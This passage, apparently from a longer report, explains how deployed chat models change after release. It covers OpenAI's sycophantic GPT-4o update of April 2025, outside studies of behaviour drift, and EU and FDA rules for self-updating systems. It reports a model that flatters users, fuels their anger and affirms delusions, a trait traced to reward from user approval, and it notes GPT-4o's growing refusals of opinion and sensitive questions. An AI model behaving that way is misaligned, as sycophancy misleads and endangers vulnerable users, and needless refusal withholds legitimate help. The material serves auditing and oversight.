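User complaints don't help detect a fault that users enjoy. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trained and tested a new version before releasing it, so this wasn't continual learning in the strict sense. But the training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this reward and other changes weakened the effect of its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

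A small change in weighting can reverse what a model learns. As an invented example, suppose the main reward gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.58, but if they make up 50%, the flattering reply does, at 0.70 to 0.60. The switch happens when ratings reach 37.5% of the total.

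OpenAI checked the update in several ways before releasing it.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good, but none tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the new version |
| Safety tests | Mostly covered direct harm by malicious users |
| Hands-on testing by expert staff | Some testers said the behaviour "felt" slightly off |

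The user trial was very unlikely to catch the sycophancy, because it relied on the same kind of approval that had helped to cause it. Only the expert testers noticed anything before the release, and they hadn't been asked to look for sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the good metrics than to the testers' vague unease, and went ahead with the release. It now calls that the wrong decision and says it will block future releases over such concerns.

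A developer could also investigate testers' unease about a new version, rather than only weigh it, by having them compare the old and new versions' replies blind. If OpenAI's testers had found that the new version agreed with everything, the company would have known it was missing a test for sycophancy.

After the release, OpenAI watched usage and feedback for about two days before concluding that something was wrong. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could fix the problem quickly because it had saved that version, but only because the fault was obvious to so many people.

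OpenAI's explanation was tentative even though it had the training data, the rewards and both versions of the model. The update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI says each may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined. Like the refund agent's new memories and new selection rule, these changes may have caused most of their harm together.

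### Different models under one name

Outsiders can usually see only a model's answers. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then the models behind ChatGPT. The study shows how easily a change in scores can mislead.

| GPT-4's results | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers identified correctly | 84.0% | 51.1% |
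| Sensitive questions answered directly | 21% | 5% |
| Opinion questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Code that ran as written | 52% | 10% |
| The same code with extra text removed | 52% | 70% |

The June version's code seemed much worse only because the model had added formatting marks around it, which stopped it from running. With the marks removed, more of its programs were correct than the March version's. The arithmetic score is also misleading, because half of the 1,000 numbers were prime and the June version almost always answered that a number wasn't, so it scored about 50% without doing any arithmetic. It had stopped following the instruction to reason step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. Without that instruction, the March version scored only 59.6% and the June version 51.0%.

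Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions, and that this explains many of the changes. In a direct test, its success at giving a yes-or-no answer in square brackets fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. The June version did use the brackets, but it failed because it capitalized the answer.

The results on sensitive questions are more relevant to a safety audit. GPT-4 became more cautious. The share of the 100 questions it answered fell from 21% to 5%, which is very unlikely to be chance. GPT-3.5's share rose from 2% to 8%, but a change that small could be noise. Chen and colleagues measured noise on the opinion questions, where GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers between March and June. When they asked the same version twice, only 2.8% of the answers differed for March and 7.0% for June, so most of the change was real.

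*ChatLog* (2023) tested ChatGPT on questions from 21 benchmarks every month, and on some of them every day. Chen and colleagues report that an early version of that work found mostly small shifts, below 5%, on common benchmarks. *ChatLog* does not try to explain why ChatGPT changed.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) studied how ChatGPT responds to people who seem to be losing touch with reality. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user with ideas such as secret weather control in 20-turn conversations. Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded every reply for good behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help, and bad behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true.

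In October 2025, the researchers tested a ChatGPT-5 model through OpenAI's API, using the same 14 opening messages that an earlier benchmark had used in August to test a model of the same name. Bad behaviour had outweighed good by about ten to one in August, but good outweighed bad by a similar margin in October. GPT-4o scored about the same in both months, so a change in the test itself is unlikely to explain the reversal.

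The size of the reversal is less certain because it was estimated from 14 conversations per test, graded by GPT-5. The research assistants gave the October conversations average scores of 5.05 for good behaviour and 1.95 for bad, a ratio of less than three to one. They also agreed only moderately with each other when grading individual replies. Kaplan criticises this study and the two from 2023 for not stating how small a change they could have detected.

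Kirgis and colleagues couldn't determine what had changed. OpenAI's documentation says that the name refers to whichever version ChatGPT is currently using, so the company may have substituted new weights, or it may have altered the system prompt, a safety filter or the numerical precision of the weights. These causes are hard to distinguish from outside. In the week of the GPT-4o episode, anyone who tested the model on the Thursday morning, the Saturday, the Monday morning and the Wednesday would have seen its behaviour change three times, once because of the system prompt and twice because of the weights. OpenAI could separate the two causes by running each saved set of weights with each saved prompt.

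Auditing a model through an API may not show how the model of the same name behaves in the product most people use. Kirgis and colleagues also tested both models in ChatGPT, with assistants copying messages across by hand. GPT-4o scored 7.40 for bad behaviour in ChatGPT and 12.70 through the API, even though OpenAI provides that API version specifically so that people can study ChatGPT's behaviour.

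Averages over a whole conversation can also hide changes within it. In ChatGPT, GPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often overall, but GPT-4o did so mostly in the first few turns, while ChatGPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on. A test that stopped after five turns would have made GPT-4o look better, even though its suggestions became rarer as the user's delusions grew.

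Users notice such changes quickly, so their complaints are good evidence that a model has changed. But complaints don't reliably show whether it has become worse, because users don't necessarily want the safer model. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many people complained that it was cold and had forgotten their rapport, even though GPT-4o behaved badly about three times as much as GPT-5 by Kirgis and colleagues' measure. OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying customers.

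A change in behaviour doesn't prove value drift. ChatGPT-5's reversal was an improvement, and OpenAI may have intended it. Release notes could help show whether a change was intended, but OpenAI admits that its notes for the GPT-4o update didn't contain enough information about the changes.

### Which products change their weights

Most well-known assistants adapt to individuals by keeping notes. Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that ChatGPT remembers details about its users and that Anthropic's Claude Code takes notes on their preferences and feedback. Products that learn by updating their weights mostly adapt to a company or a team.

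| Product | What changes with use | Who shares the change |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Remembered details | One user |
| Claude Code | Written notes | One user |
| Personal AI | Stored memories and a model trained on them | One user |
| Engram | Weights | One team |
| Trajectory | Weights | One customer company |
| Composer, as of March 2026 | Weights | All its users |

Trajectory trains models for other businesses on the use of their products. Its customers include Harvey in law and Decagon in customer support. MediaPost, a trade publication, reports that Trajectory retrains the models weekly and hopes to do so hourly or after every interaction. According to AI Engineer, which organises industry conferences, each update has to pass the customer's own tests and approval process before release. The approval process at least identifies who approved a change, but a law firm's tests will mostly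 be about law and may miss a change in values. Trajectory also trains on interactions with older versions of a model, which Cursor avoids because it risks making the model overdo a habit.

Engram's founders want a model to know a company as well as someone who has worked there for several years. In *Memory and Continual Learning*, an interview by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, they say they train a team's knowledge into the model's weights. Their work with Microsoft 365 was still a pilot in August 2026, according to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*. A model trained this way might mainly learn facts about projects and customers, but the same training could also teach it how the team treats its customers.

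The clearest claim of a separate model for each person comes from Personal AI. *Next wave of AI is personal*, an older company page, describes a language model that is trained entirely on one user's library of memories and imitates how that person writes. Users can read the library, so they have a record of the training data. In October 2026, the company announced MODEL-4, which lets phone companies offer personal AI on every subscriber's line (Personal AI, 2026). A service like that could use notes, separate weights or both, so the announcement isn't good evidence that millions of people will soon have their own adapters.

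A single product can also learn through both notes and weights, which the table separates. In April 2025, ChatGPT used a person's memories only in that person's own conversations, but their thumbs-up ratings could also help train the model that everyone shared. Clearing the memories would not have changed the shared model.

### Records that regulators require

The European Union's AI Act is one of the few laws that mention systems which keep learning after release. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses like hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

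Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. For example, a hiring tool might learn from managers' choices of whom to interview. Managers mostly interview applicants the tool ranked highly, so their choices can appear to confirm its mistakes. A developer could reduce this by having managers interview a few applicants at random.

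The Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and developers must generally keep these logs for at least six months. That may be too short for slow drift. If a hiring tool began to change in March and somebody noticed in December, the developer could already have deleted the most useful logs. Developers must keep the technical documentation for ten years, but it describes the system and the changes made to it, so it can't replace a record of what users did.

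A high-risk system normally needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. Article 43 of the EU AI Act makes an exception for systems that keep learning, provided that the developer described the changes in advance and the first assessment covered them. Unplanned drift falls outside this exception. It counts as a substantial modification if it causes the system to no longer meet the Act's requirements or changes the system's purpose. The developer has to detect the drift before it can lead to a new assessment, and the Act doesn't specify how small a change the developer's tests should be able to find.

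Most coding agents and chatbots aren't high-risk under the Act. Developers of general-purpose models must still keep their technical documentation up to date, including how they trained and tested the model, and give it to regulators on request, but most of it isn't public.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach to medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with a device, and can then make the changes the plan describes without applying again each time. Congress authorised these plans in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on their use for AI in December 2024.

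The plan has three parts. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, including whether they will be automatic and whether they will apply to every device or only to some, such as those at one hospital. The second sets out the data, the retraining method, the tests and the results an update must achieve to be released. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. A device that updated itself every five hours could in principle follow such a plan, but every version would have to pass the agreed tests.

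This resembles declaring in advance where behaviour is supposed to change, and it has the same weakness. Suppose a plan lets a manufacturer retrain a skin-cancer detector on images from new cameras and includes an accuracy test for each camera. If retraining also made the detector less accurate on dark skin, the manufacturer would find out only if the plan included a test for that.

The FDA also asks manufacturers to consider how the planned changes affect one another and their combined effect. OpenAI would have benefited from such an assessment before its April 2025 update.
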